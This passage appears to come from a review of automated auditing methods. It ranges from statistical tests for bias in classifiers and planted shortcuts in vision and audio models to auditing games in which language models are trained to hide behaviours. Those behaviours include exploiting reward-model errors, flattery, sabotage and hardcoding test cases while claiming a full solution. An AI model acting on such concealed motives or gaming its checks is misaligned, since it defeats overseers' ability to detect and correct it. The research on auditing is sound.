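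This result is significant at the common threshold of 0.05. But if the researchers test 50 attributes, two or three will probably fall below that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of attributes, which gives 0.001 here, and keeps the probability of any false findings below 5 percent. The split of 16 to 4 is not significant at the corrected threshold, but a split of 18 to 2 would be. A split of 80 to 20 among 1,000 applications would also be significant, although the effect size is still 0.06. In the earlier example with ten hypotheses and 20 images, the same correction raises the number of correct predictions required from 15 to 17.

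To save computation, Arcuschin and colleagues start with 200 applications, add more in stages and check the results each time. Repeated checks give chance more opportunities, so they use a rule from clinical trials, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which is very strict at first. If t is the fraction of the available applications used so far, the threshold is

2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and z is the value that makes the threshold equal the Bonferroni limit when t = 1. With a limit of 0.001, the threshold halfway through is about 3 in a million. The researchers also drop an attribute once it has at least 25 discordant pairs and its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1 percent. Stopping early reduces computation by about a third.

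### How to read a pass or a failure

Passing this procedure is good evidence that a model treats the two versions differently. Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 such results, with effects between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points. Only 35 of the 52 have 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all of them passed a stricter test. This is probably because the interval calculation treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants. Ignoring the pairing makes the intervals wider than necessary.

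A failed test is harder to interpret, because the procedure probably misses many effects of ordinary size. With 1,600 pairs, a significance threshold of 0.001 and a fifth of the pairs discordant, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 percentage points, but the average effect found was only 3.4 points. In a separate check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to "always" approve or reject applicants with a given attribute, and the procedure detected 34 of 40 such cases. An effect that strong is much easier to detect than a shift of a few points.

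The wording of the variations also affects the estimated effect. For nine attributes in the hiring task, the researchers regenerated the pairs three times. The direction of the effect never changed, and the estimates typically varied by less than a point, but one gender attribute gave 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Five of the nine attributes had not reached significance before, yet they also raised acceptance every time, by slightly more on average than the four that had, so a stable direction is weak evidence on its own.

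Even a clean edit can carry two meanings. Adding Spanish to a CV shows a language skill but may also suggest an ethnic background. To separate the two, Arcuschin and colleagues also tested French, German and Mandarin, using 200 CVs and four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. The effects of French and German were between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and the effect of Mandarin was 5.5 points in one model and at most 2.5 in the others. These differences hint that more than language skill is involved. However, none of the results passed the full procedure, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, where the researchers first found the Spanish effect.

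### Rules that a program can check

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid ambiguity by having a language model write every candidate as a line of code that is true or false for any input, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Nobody then has to judge whether the attribute is present, but such rules can't capture topics or styles, such as a formal tone. After repairing faulty code and removing duplicates, the researchers had 172 rules left from 625 candidates.

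The first step was to test for correlation by counting how often each rule and label occurred together in 70 percent of 5,000 labelled training examples. The other 30 percent were set aside. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the rule and the label are unrelated. With three labels, there are 516 such tests, so the Bonferroni limit would be about 0.0001.

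Instead, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results, here to 5 percent. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 516, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. The largest p-value accepted was about 0.004, about 40 times the Bonferroni limit. More false findings can get through at this stage, but each rule must then show a significant association again in the 30 percent kept aside. The researchers selected ten of the rules that did.

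The evidence so far concerns only the data. To see whether a model uses a rule, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples where the rule predicts the wrong label, such as sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the model labels these pairs as contradictions more often than pairs without a negation word, it may be relying on negation. All ten rules passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa. But the two groups can differ in other ways, so the screening cannot establish the cause.

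Counterfactual edits test the cause more directly. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, checks the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. By contrast, Arcuschin and colleagues use only OpenAI models to propose attributes, write variations and judge them, which makes a shared bias more likely.

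The researchers then measure how much each edit changes the subject model's probability for the label linked to the rule. A paired t-test compares the average change with its standard error. They count a rule as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the p-value is below 0.01. Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so the edits did not support five of the dependences suggested by the screening.

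A control with film reviews gave the result Ravuru and Srivastava expected. Words such as "excellent" correlate strongly with positive labels because they express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. Edits that removed the words but kept the opinion changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 rules tested on two review datasets counted as used.

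When GPT-4o finds several rules that apply to one example, it removes all of those patterns together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one rule. Edits can also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept it. For sentence comparison, the figure was 45 of 50, and the failures included softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the correct label, a model without any shortcut could lower its probability for the original label by up to 100 points on those edits, or by up to 10 points on average. The confirmed rules produced average drops of about 7 to 15 points in BERT, so changed labels could explain some of these drops. This explanation is less likely for at least three rules about contradictions, because RoBERTa's average change on the same edits stayed below 3 points, compared with about 7 to 10 for BERT.

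A test can also reject a shortcut that the model really uses, as may have happened with the rule about "always" and "never". The rule applied to only 1 percent of contradictions, and only 27 examples yielded usable edits. BERT's probability fell by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 examples. Relative to the spread between examples, the effect was slightly larger than for negation words, at 0.32 compared with 0.28. With so few examples, the test had only a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with BERT ignoring the rule, but it is just as consistent with BERT using it. Shortcuts that nobody has listed may often involve rare attributes like this one, since people are more likely to have noticed the common ones. If so, strict tests on existing data would reject many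 of them for lack of examples, unless an agent writes more.

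## Tests on vision and audio models with planted shortcuts

When an agent studies an ordinary model and finds nothing, researchers can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the agent missed something. If they plant a shortcut in the model, they know what the agent should find. Some write the shortcut into the model as a rule, while others train a model on skewed data and then check that it learned the skew.

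### Functions with exceptions

The earliest of these tests used small functions in place of trained models. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, has 1,000 functions that take numbers, 1,000 that take strings of letters and 275 that take words. An agent could run a function on any input but not see its code. To imitate a neuron that responds to a concept, the researchers gave a language model a hidden instruction to judge whether a word relates to, say, road transport. The function's output was the probability the model assigned to "yes".

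The researchers built exceptions into some functions. In 15 percent of the numerical functions, they replaced part of the output with noise close to the function's average. They also made some factual functions fail for one region, so a function that returns a country's capital might return "undefined" for South America. Such an exception resembles a rare failure mode because the function works normally on almost all inputs but fails on a small, describable class of them.

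The best agent, which used GPT-4, often described a function's general behaviour correctly but missed local details, including small exceptions. In one run, the function stayed near 9.7 for low inputs and near 0.7 for high ones, with a steep drop around 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but it misread these results and reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

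In other cases the agent never tried a revealing input. Agents tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. Schwettmann and colleagues scored descriptions of word functions with a three-way multiple-choice test, where guessing scores one third. For functions that respond to concepts, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it chose all its own inputs. When the researchers instead gave it ten words, two of them related to the concept, it scored 0.89 without running any experiments, and adding experiments did not raise the score. On factual functions, adding experiments to the supplied examples raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

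Rare failures are easy to miss for the same reason. The shortest corrupted intervals in FIND had a length of 5, about 2 percent of the range from −128 to 128. Twenty random inputs would all miss such an interval about two times in three. An agent can avoid this on a number line by testing every whole number, but it can't test every kind of photograph. FIND's prompt for numerical functions also warned agents that an interval might behave differently, a hint that may be missing in a real audit.

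The scoring also put little weight on exceptions. For a factual function with an exception, only two of the ten test questions came from the affected region, so a description that ignored the exception could still score 0.8. For numerical functions, the agent's code passed if its mean squared error was below 10 percent of the function's mean square, and ignoring a short corrupted interval would often add less error than that. A high average score on FIND is therefore weak evidence that an agent finds rare faults.

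### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on a network that had learned its shortcut from data. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. Each breed appears with a particular type of background in the training pictures, and the pairings change in the test pictures. The network classified 73.1 percent of the test pictures correctly.

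The researchers wanted to improve this figure by keeping only neurons that respond to a breed whatever the background. They first used ℓ1 regularisation, a standard statistical method, to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. MAIA then ran experiments on each one, labelling it "selective" if it responded to exactly one breed across different settings and "spurious" otherwise. The researchers fitted a new classifier to the 22 neurons MAIA labelled selective, still using pictures with the skewed backgrounds.

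| Neurons in the classifier | Number | Pictures used for fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original network) | 512 | Skewed | 0.731 |
| Statistical selection | 50 | Skewed | 0.779 |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | Skewed | 0.705 |
| Statistical selection | 22 | Skewed | 0.757 |
| MAIA's selection | 22 | Skewed | 0.837 |
| Statistical selection | 147 | Balanced | 0.830 |
| Statistical selection | 22 | Balanced | 0.865 |

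MAIA's selection beat the original network by 10.6 percentage points, but part of that gain may come from using fewer neurons, since the statistical selection of 50 neurons had already raised accuracy to 0.779. A fairer comparison is with the statistical selection of 22 neurons fitted to the same skewed pictures, which MAIA's selection beat by 8 points. MAIA's selection also came within 3 points of the statistical selection of 22 neurons fitted to balanced pictures. That selection needed only 320 pictures, but balancing a dataset requires knowing which feature to balance.

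MAIA had no balanced pictures, but its prompt gave it much of the same information. The prompt listed the four breeds and five environments in the training data: beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow. It also defined a neuron as spurious if its response to a breed depended on context, and suggested testing "different dog breeds or background features". Rott Shaham and colleagues write that they never specified the spurious correlations. This is true in that the prompt did not reveal which breed went with which background, but it left little doubt about the type of shortcut to look for.

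With that information, a short script could have generated pictures of all 20 combinations of breed and environment and kept the neurons that responded to one breed in all five environments. The researchers did not compare MAIA with such a script, so it is unclear how much the agent's own reasoning contributed. MAIA also generated its test pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Spawrious pictures came from version 1.4, so the test pictures probably looked much like the training data. An agent auditing a classifier of hospital X-rays would not have that advantage.

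The experiment counts as blind recovery only in a weak sense, but it shows that an agent's tests can be accurate enough to improve a model. A good written description alone would not have shown this.

### A benchmark of 130 detectors

Li and colleagues gave SAIA the more open task of working out which attribute each detector relied on. They built each detector by combining two existing models with a rule, rather than training it to have the shortcut. This let them choose the attribute and how strongly the detector depended on it.

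In the bird detector that relies on beaches, Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, first looks for a bird. If it finds one, SigLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, checks for a beach. For dependences on a person's age or gender, FairFace, a classifier of faces, replaces SigLIP. If O(x) is Grounding DINO's score for picture x, the combined detector returns:

- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if there is no bird
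- O(x) if there is a bird on a beach
- (1 − α) × O(x) if there is a bird but no beach

The strength parameter α lies between 0 and 1, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a higher value means stronger or weaker reliance. The main text describes α as the number that multiplies the score, which would make a high α mean weak reliance, but it also says that higher values mean stronger reliance. The appendix equates α = 1 with no discount, then reports that accuracy collapses as α rises above 0.5. The formula above comes from a poster by Li and colleagues, and in it a higher α means stronger reliance.

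The researchers tested α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. If Grounding DINO gives an inland gull a score of 0.8, the detector returns 0.08 at α = 0.9 and 0.40 at α = 0.5. A score of 0.08 is within the range for pictures with no bird.

The appendix lists these combinations of object and attribute:

| Group | Attributes | Detectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Five colours, two materials | 31 | Bus detector that prefers red buses |
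| Context | Six settings, and states such as "flying" | 40 | Keyboard detector that prefers keyboards in use |
| Demographic | Gender, age | 30 | Tie detector that prefers men |
| Counterfactual demographic | Gender, age, with the stereotype reversed | 30 | Tie detector that prefers women |

The listed detectors total 131, one more than the 130 that Li and colleagues report. Their figure of 18 types seems to count each colour, material, setting, gender and age group separately, plus one type for the object's state. These types fall into only six broader kinds of attribute: colour, material, setting, state, gender and age. SAIA's prompt already mentions settings and demographic differences as possible biases, and 93 of the 131 detectors have biases of these kinds. The benchmark therefore varies the objects and the particular attributes far more than the kind of shortcut.

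### How SAIA compared with simpler methods

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first followed MILAN and described what the highest-scoring pictures had in common, without running experiments. The second worked like MAIA, with SAIA's tools and backbone model but no self-reflection. The third ran ten MAIA-style agents independently and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score.

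SAIA's average predictiveness rose towards the ceiling and overtook all three alternatives at both strengths. Li and colleagues plot these results as curves without tabulating the values. Scores for the weaker dependences were lower and took more rounds to level off. The comparison with ten separate agents is especially useful because SAIA could use up to ten rounds. If extra attempts alone explained its advantage, ten agents should have done about as well, particularly since the researchers chose their best explanation by the same score.

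Predictiveness may still favour SAIA, because SAIA's stopping test uses the same kind of generated pictures. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison without pictures. They gave GPT-4 the true description of a planted dependence, one explanation from SAIA and one from another method, and asked which explanation was closer in meaning to the true description. They repeated each comparison ten times. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's explanation 59 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the other method. The preference was smaller for weaker dependences.

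SAIA's advantage here is modest, since chance would give 50 percent. GPT-4 preferred the alternative in about four comparisons out of ten, even when it ran no experiments. This is probably partly because the benchmark makes exemplars unusually informative. At α = 0.9, a picture without the attribute can't score above 0.1. If the image collection contains enough birds on beaches, every exemplar for the beach-dependent detector will show a beach, and a captioning method may only need to detect the beach. Trained models rarely follow such a clean rule, so experiments may matter more for them than this comparison suggests.

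The counterfactual detectors come closest to testing whether SAIA can find something unexpected. SAIA's explanations were less predictive for these detectors than for those that followed a stereotype, but the explanations still improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues conclude that SAIA can find unintuitive dependences rather than only repeating familiar biases.

The improvement supports this conclusion, since a backbone model that only repeated stereotypes would keep giving the wrong answer. But only the direction of the effect is surprising, and an agent that routinely compares men with women will find a preference for either. The lower scores could also have causes besides the backbone's prior beliefs. The researchers mention that these combinations are unusual for the image generator, and faulty pictures could lower the score of a correct explanation.

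### When two attributes matter

Li and colleagues built ten more detectors that each relied on two attributes. Five gave a full score only when both were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. The other five used the same pairs but needed only one of the two. The table shows how many detectors of each type fell into each category.

| Rule and agent | Found both attributes | Found one | Found neither |
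|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both required, MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either sufficient, SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either sufficient, MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five detectors that required both (80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 99 percent) and in one of the five that accepted either (20 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 72 percent). Even if SAIA did equally well on both types, five successes among ten detectors would split at least this unevenly about one time in five, by Fisher's exact test. The result suggests that detectors accepting either attribute are harder for SAIA but does not establish it.

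But there is good reason to expect a difference. Suppose a detector accepts benches that are wooden or on a beach, and the agent starts with a picture of a wooden bench on a beach. If it changes only the wood to metal, the score stays high because of the beach, and if it changes only the beach to a street, the score stays high because of the wood. Each attribute therefore seems not to matter. To detect their effect, the agent has to change both at once or start with a picture that has only one of them. For this detector, SAIA concluded that the model preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

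Li and colleagues suggest that the agents stop once they have found one attribute. That could explain why SAIA found only one of the two attributes for one detector, but not why it found neither for three others. In their appendix, they also suggest that the agent has trouble isolating the attributes and sometimes reports something that accompanies them, which fits the park-bench answer. Shortcuts with substitutes may be common in trained models, because a photograph often contains several cues to the same label. If so, this weakness could matter more than the small experiment suggests.

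### Shortcuts in sound

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) studies audio models that had learned their shortcuts from real recordings. The method follows a fixed series of steps and does not choose new experiments in response to results, so it is not an agent. It is still relevant to whether language models can name a shortcut without a list of candidates.

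The researchers chose five target sounds and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the target came with its companion and another on recordings where the companion was absent. Both classifiers used the same clips for the other four classes. The researchers counted a model trained with the companion as having learned the shortcut if it did significantly better on test clips with the companion than on clips without it. Four of the five models met this condition.

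To explain a classifier, the method divides each clip into 0.1-second segments and silences different combinations to see which ones affect the output. It keeps the most important 10% or so of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. A text model reads each audio model's descriptions of 30 clips per class and extracts up to five recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

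Each score below is the average of the recall for the target sound (the share of clips of that sound that the model recognised) and the recall for all other clips.

| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | Relevant concept reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
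| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None about clocks |

The averages understate the drop in recall for the target sound. The other clips were identical in both tests, so the whole change comes from the target sound. For liquids, a fall of 0.27 in the average means that recall for the liquid clips fell by about 54 percentage points.

Bolaños and colleagues count three of the four learned shortcuts as clearly identified. "Speaking" leaves out the speaker's gender, but the model may have relied on speech in general, so the broader label could be correct. For wind, the method produced only "Continuous Sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening to the clips. One of the six audio models recognised the wind, but the agreement rule discarded its answer because the others did not. Requiring agreement protects against invented sounds,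 but it can also remove a correct observation that only one model can make, which is a serious drawback in a search for unfamiliar shortcuts.

The evidence for the wind shortcut is also less clear than it appears in the table. The test clips with and without wind were different recordings, not edited versions of the same ones. The classifier trained without wind also scored higher on the windy clips (0.845) than on the others (0.762). Some of the difference for the skewed model may therefore arise because the birds were easier to recognise in the windy recordings.

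The researchers report that the method never named a companion sound for a model that had not learned to use it. It did produce other odd concepts, which for the applause classifier trained without laughter were "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Explosion" to audio models misidentifying applause, and "Beep" to music that the method had cut into short fragments. They found crowd-related labels on 21 of the 30 applause clips and music-related labels on 15.

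The paper presents "Crowd Noise" and "Beep" as a sign that the method can find shortcuts beyond the planted ones. Crowd noise may be one, since nobody had chosen it in advance. But the researchers did not test the classifier on applause without a crowd, as they had done for laughter, so crowd noise remains a candidate. "Beep" is a weaker candidate because the researchers say the method itself created the sound.

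### Planted shortcuts already have names

To plant a shortcut in one of SAIA's detectors, Li and colleagues had to describe the attribute to SigLIP in words or choose one of FairFace's categories. Every correct answer in the benchmark is therefore a short phrase that an existing model can recognise. The agent can usually give the same phrase to the image generator to make test pictures. An unanticipated shortcut in a trained model may not match any short phrase that an existing model can recognise or an image generator can follow. For example, some classifiers use high-frequency patterns that no everyday phrase would make an image generator draw.

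Rott Shaham and colleagues ran into this limit with the artificial neurons they built to test MAIA. Those neurons relied on software that finds objects from text, so the researchers could not imitate neurons that detect edges, or neurons that respond to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres. People can at least describe that pattern once they have noticed it, but the software could not detect it reliably enough to build a neuron from it, so these tests leave out even some describable features.

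A planted phrase may also describe the detector imperfectly. If SigLIP sometimes mistakes a sandy car park for a beach, the detector depends on whatever SigLIP classifies as a beach. The explanation "sand" might then predict the detector's scores better than "beach background" does, yet be rated worse when GPT-4 compares it with the planted phrase.

Training a model on skewed data loosens the limit, because the model may learn something other than what the experimenters had in mind, as can happen with Spawrious and the audio recordings. But the experimenters still use a label, such as "jungle" or "laughter", to choose the skew, and they can confirm that the model depends on a feature only if they have suitable test data for it.

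FIND's scoring covers only the biases that researchers built into its functions. Schwettmann and colleagues give the example of the language model inside the word functions, which has biases of its own and might associate mathematics more strongly with men than with women. An agent that discovered this while studying a function meant to respond to mathematics would get no credit.

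## Tests on language models trained to hide a behaviour

A language model accepts almost any text as input, and a fault may appear only in long conversations or with one type of user. An agent that looks for such faults is called an investigator agent. Researchers usually test one with an auditing game, in which they train an unwanted behaviour into a model, often train the model not to admit to it, and ask the agent to name the behaviour. Most of these behaviours are failure modes, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, rather than shortcuts, since no label is involved.

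### A model that plays to its grader

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built one widely used game around a hidden motive. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the game's subject model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, learned to exploit these scores. It first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor must discover that the model is exploiting known errors in reward models, not just notice a single behaviour such as favouring chocolate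 in recipes.

Four human teams played this game first. The three with access to the model's internals and training data won, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. In July 2025, Anthropic reported giving the game to an investigator agent with resources similar to the winning teams': chat, a search tool for the training data, and tools that read the model's activations. A single run succeeded 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings. That raised the success rate to 42 percent.

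Running more copies could produce the increase even if no single copy reasons better. If each run independently has a 13 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.87^4, or about 43 percent. With ten runs it would be 75 percent. If the outer loop drew on more than four runs, either the copies often settled on the same wrong idea or the loop sometimes failed to select a correct answer. Both measured success rates may be somewhat high, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test.

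Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the 2025 agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the subject model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. Tools that read activations, which seemed essential to these successes, may therefore have worked as an indirect way to search the training data for the incriminating text.

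Anthropic's second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already specified, so it does not search for unknown ones. The third, a red-teaming agent that Anthropic also used to assess its unaltered Claude 4 models, holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel without targeting a particular behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. The agent made the behaviours appear, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced and help recognise the behaviours in them.

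### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A game with one subject model cannot show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

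The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour, written as if evaluators had observed it in a fictional model called PRISM-4. Llama then shows the behaviour when a prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

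Many of these models described their planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on about 9 percent. To make the behaviours harder to discover, the researchers collected these confessions and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They then trained each subject model to imitate the rewritten answers. A stronger version of this training also penalised the original confessions, and it reduced the confession rates to about 2 and 1 percent respectively. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

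The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can set the subject model's instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it, and it keeps a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. Each tool setting gives it at most one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, it must reduce its findings to ten predictions. A language model then checks whether any of the ten matches the true behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each subject model in each of 13 tool settings, for 896 runs per setting.

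### What ten guesses measure

Under this rule, a run succeeds if the right behaviour is anywhere on the list, even if it comes last and the other nine are wrong. The score therefore measures whether the agent thought of the right hypothesis more than whether it showed that the hypothesis was true. Suppose an agent knows of 40 common faults in language models, including the planted one, and names ten at random. It would succeed 25 percent of the time without running any experiments. Because guessing can succeed this way, a success rate of 35 percent does not mean that the agent correctly diagnosed a third of the models.

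The measure is useful because generating hypotheses matters most in a search for unknown failures. But someone would still have to test each of the ten predictions, for instance with the paired comparisons that Arcuschin and colleagues used for job and loan applications. The score also ignores false alarms, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour and wrong predictions don't lower it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that did include harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

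### More prompts beat better instruments

With plain chat alone, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Most of the extra tools did not improve on this:

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Supplied openings for answers, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
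| Summaries of earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the subject model in ways that ordinary chat does not, such as having it continue a text or write the user's side of a conversation. "Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the subject model on all of them and returns the results together. The unscaffolded versions give the agent the same kind of access, but it must write each input itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many more inputs.

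Results depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the subject model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents, with the milder suppression, and in 22.2 percent of runs on models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger suppression. In that last group, which was the hardest, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

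The best tool's success rate was similarly split by training format. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies an average of about 31 percent on the two groups trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool is well suited to models trained on documents. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. The agent then reads the experimenters' description of the behaviour, which is much easier than working it out from examples.

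### Good evidence, wrong answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their raw output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three likely causes.

Agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with this tool succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents that could write the start of the subject model's answer often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway, which revealed little.

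Noisy tools also create false leads. One condition gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an open-source auditing agent that works through a set of prepared scenarios, most of them about sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the subject model about a third as often as agents with plain chat did. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents identify the model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat), but the success rate for a model with strong views on animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Steering the subject model's activations towards honesty could also create false leads, because the steered model often admitted to faults it did not have.

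The third cause is that an agent can have the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. In one planted behaviour, Hardcode Test Cases, the model responds to unsolvable programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the known tests and presenting it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder found an active feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which points to the right area. Agents responded by asking the model generic coding questions and puzzles, and did not discover the cheating.

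The same tool worked much better on a model with the Anti-AI Regulation behaviour, which is to express scepticism when a conversation turns to specific AI legislation. With plain chat, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents with the milder suppression. With the sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. The tool probably helped more here because an agent that knows the topic only has to ask about an AI law to bring out the scepticism. To expose the hard-coded tests, an agent must think of setting an impossible problem, and no feature label suggested that.

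Even for Anti-AI Regulation, agents with scaffolded text completion did better than those with the sparse autoencoder, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs. Agents with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14.

### Do white-box tools help an agent?

AuditBench found that white-box tools were of limited help. On models trained on documents with the milder suppression, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on demonstrations with the same suppression, the average hardly changed. With the stronger suppression, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with plain chat.

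In a discussion of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one reader found this surprising, because the researchers had trained the models only to resist questioning, and one might expect the activations to still reveal the hidden behaviour. Another reader replied that the results are stronger evidence against current white-box methods than against white-box methods in general, which are a very broad class. Later work in 2026 gives some support to that reply, though each positive result comes with a restriction.

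*AuditBench*'s own steering tool lowered the success rate, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that new steering methods raised it from 42–44 percent to about 83–91 percent. The test covered only the models trained on documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark. Scaffolded text completion already reaches 83–87 percent on these models, so steering can match a good black-box tool there.

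Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They drew on a pool of nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known planted behaviours, and trained the same add-on to report the behaviour of whichever version they attached it to. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 percent of runs with the add-on, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best earlier white-box tool. Those comparison figures seem to come from an earlier version of the benchmark, and the add-on would have almost no lead over the 58.0 percent in the current version.

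The add-on learned from planted behaviours, so it may be worse at reporting faults that nobody planted. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this. The model reported a behaviour in 22 to 26 percent of answers when they introduced it after training the add-on, and in 8 to 10 percent when it was already in the model before that training. The add-on also revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model preferences in a Llama version of Anthropic's game, but never the motive that links them.

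Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to that game with a stronger backbone, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a new white-box tool called a natural language autoencoder. The tool uses two copies of the subject model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions must carry information about the activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs without access to the training data. Agents without the tool succeeded in under 3 percent of runs, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic data did not help.

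That is a real gain on a hard task, but the experimenters' knowledge contributed to it. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the tool's output mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The tool mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

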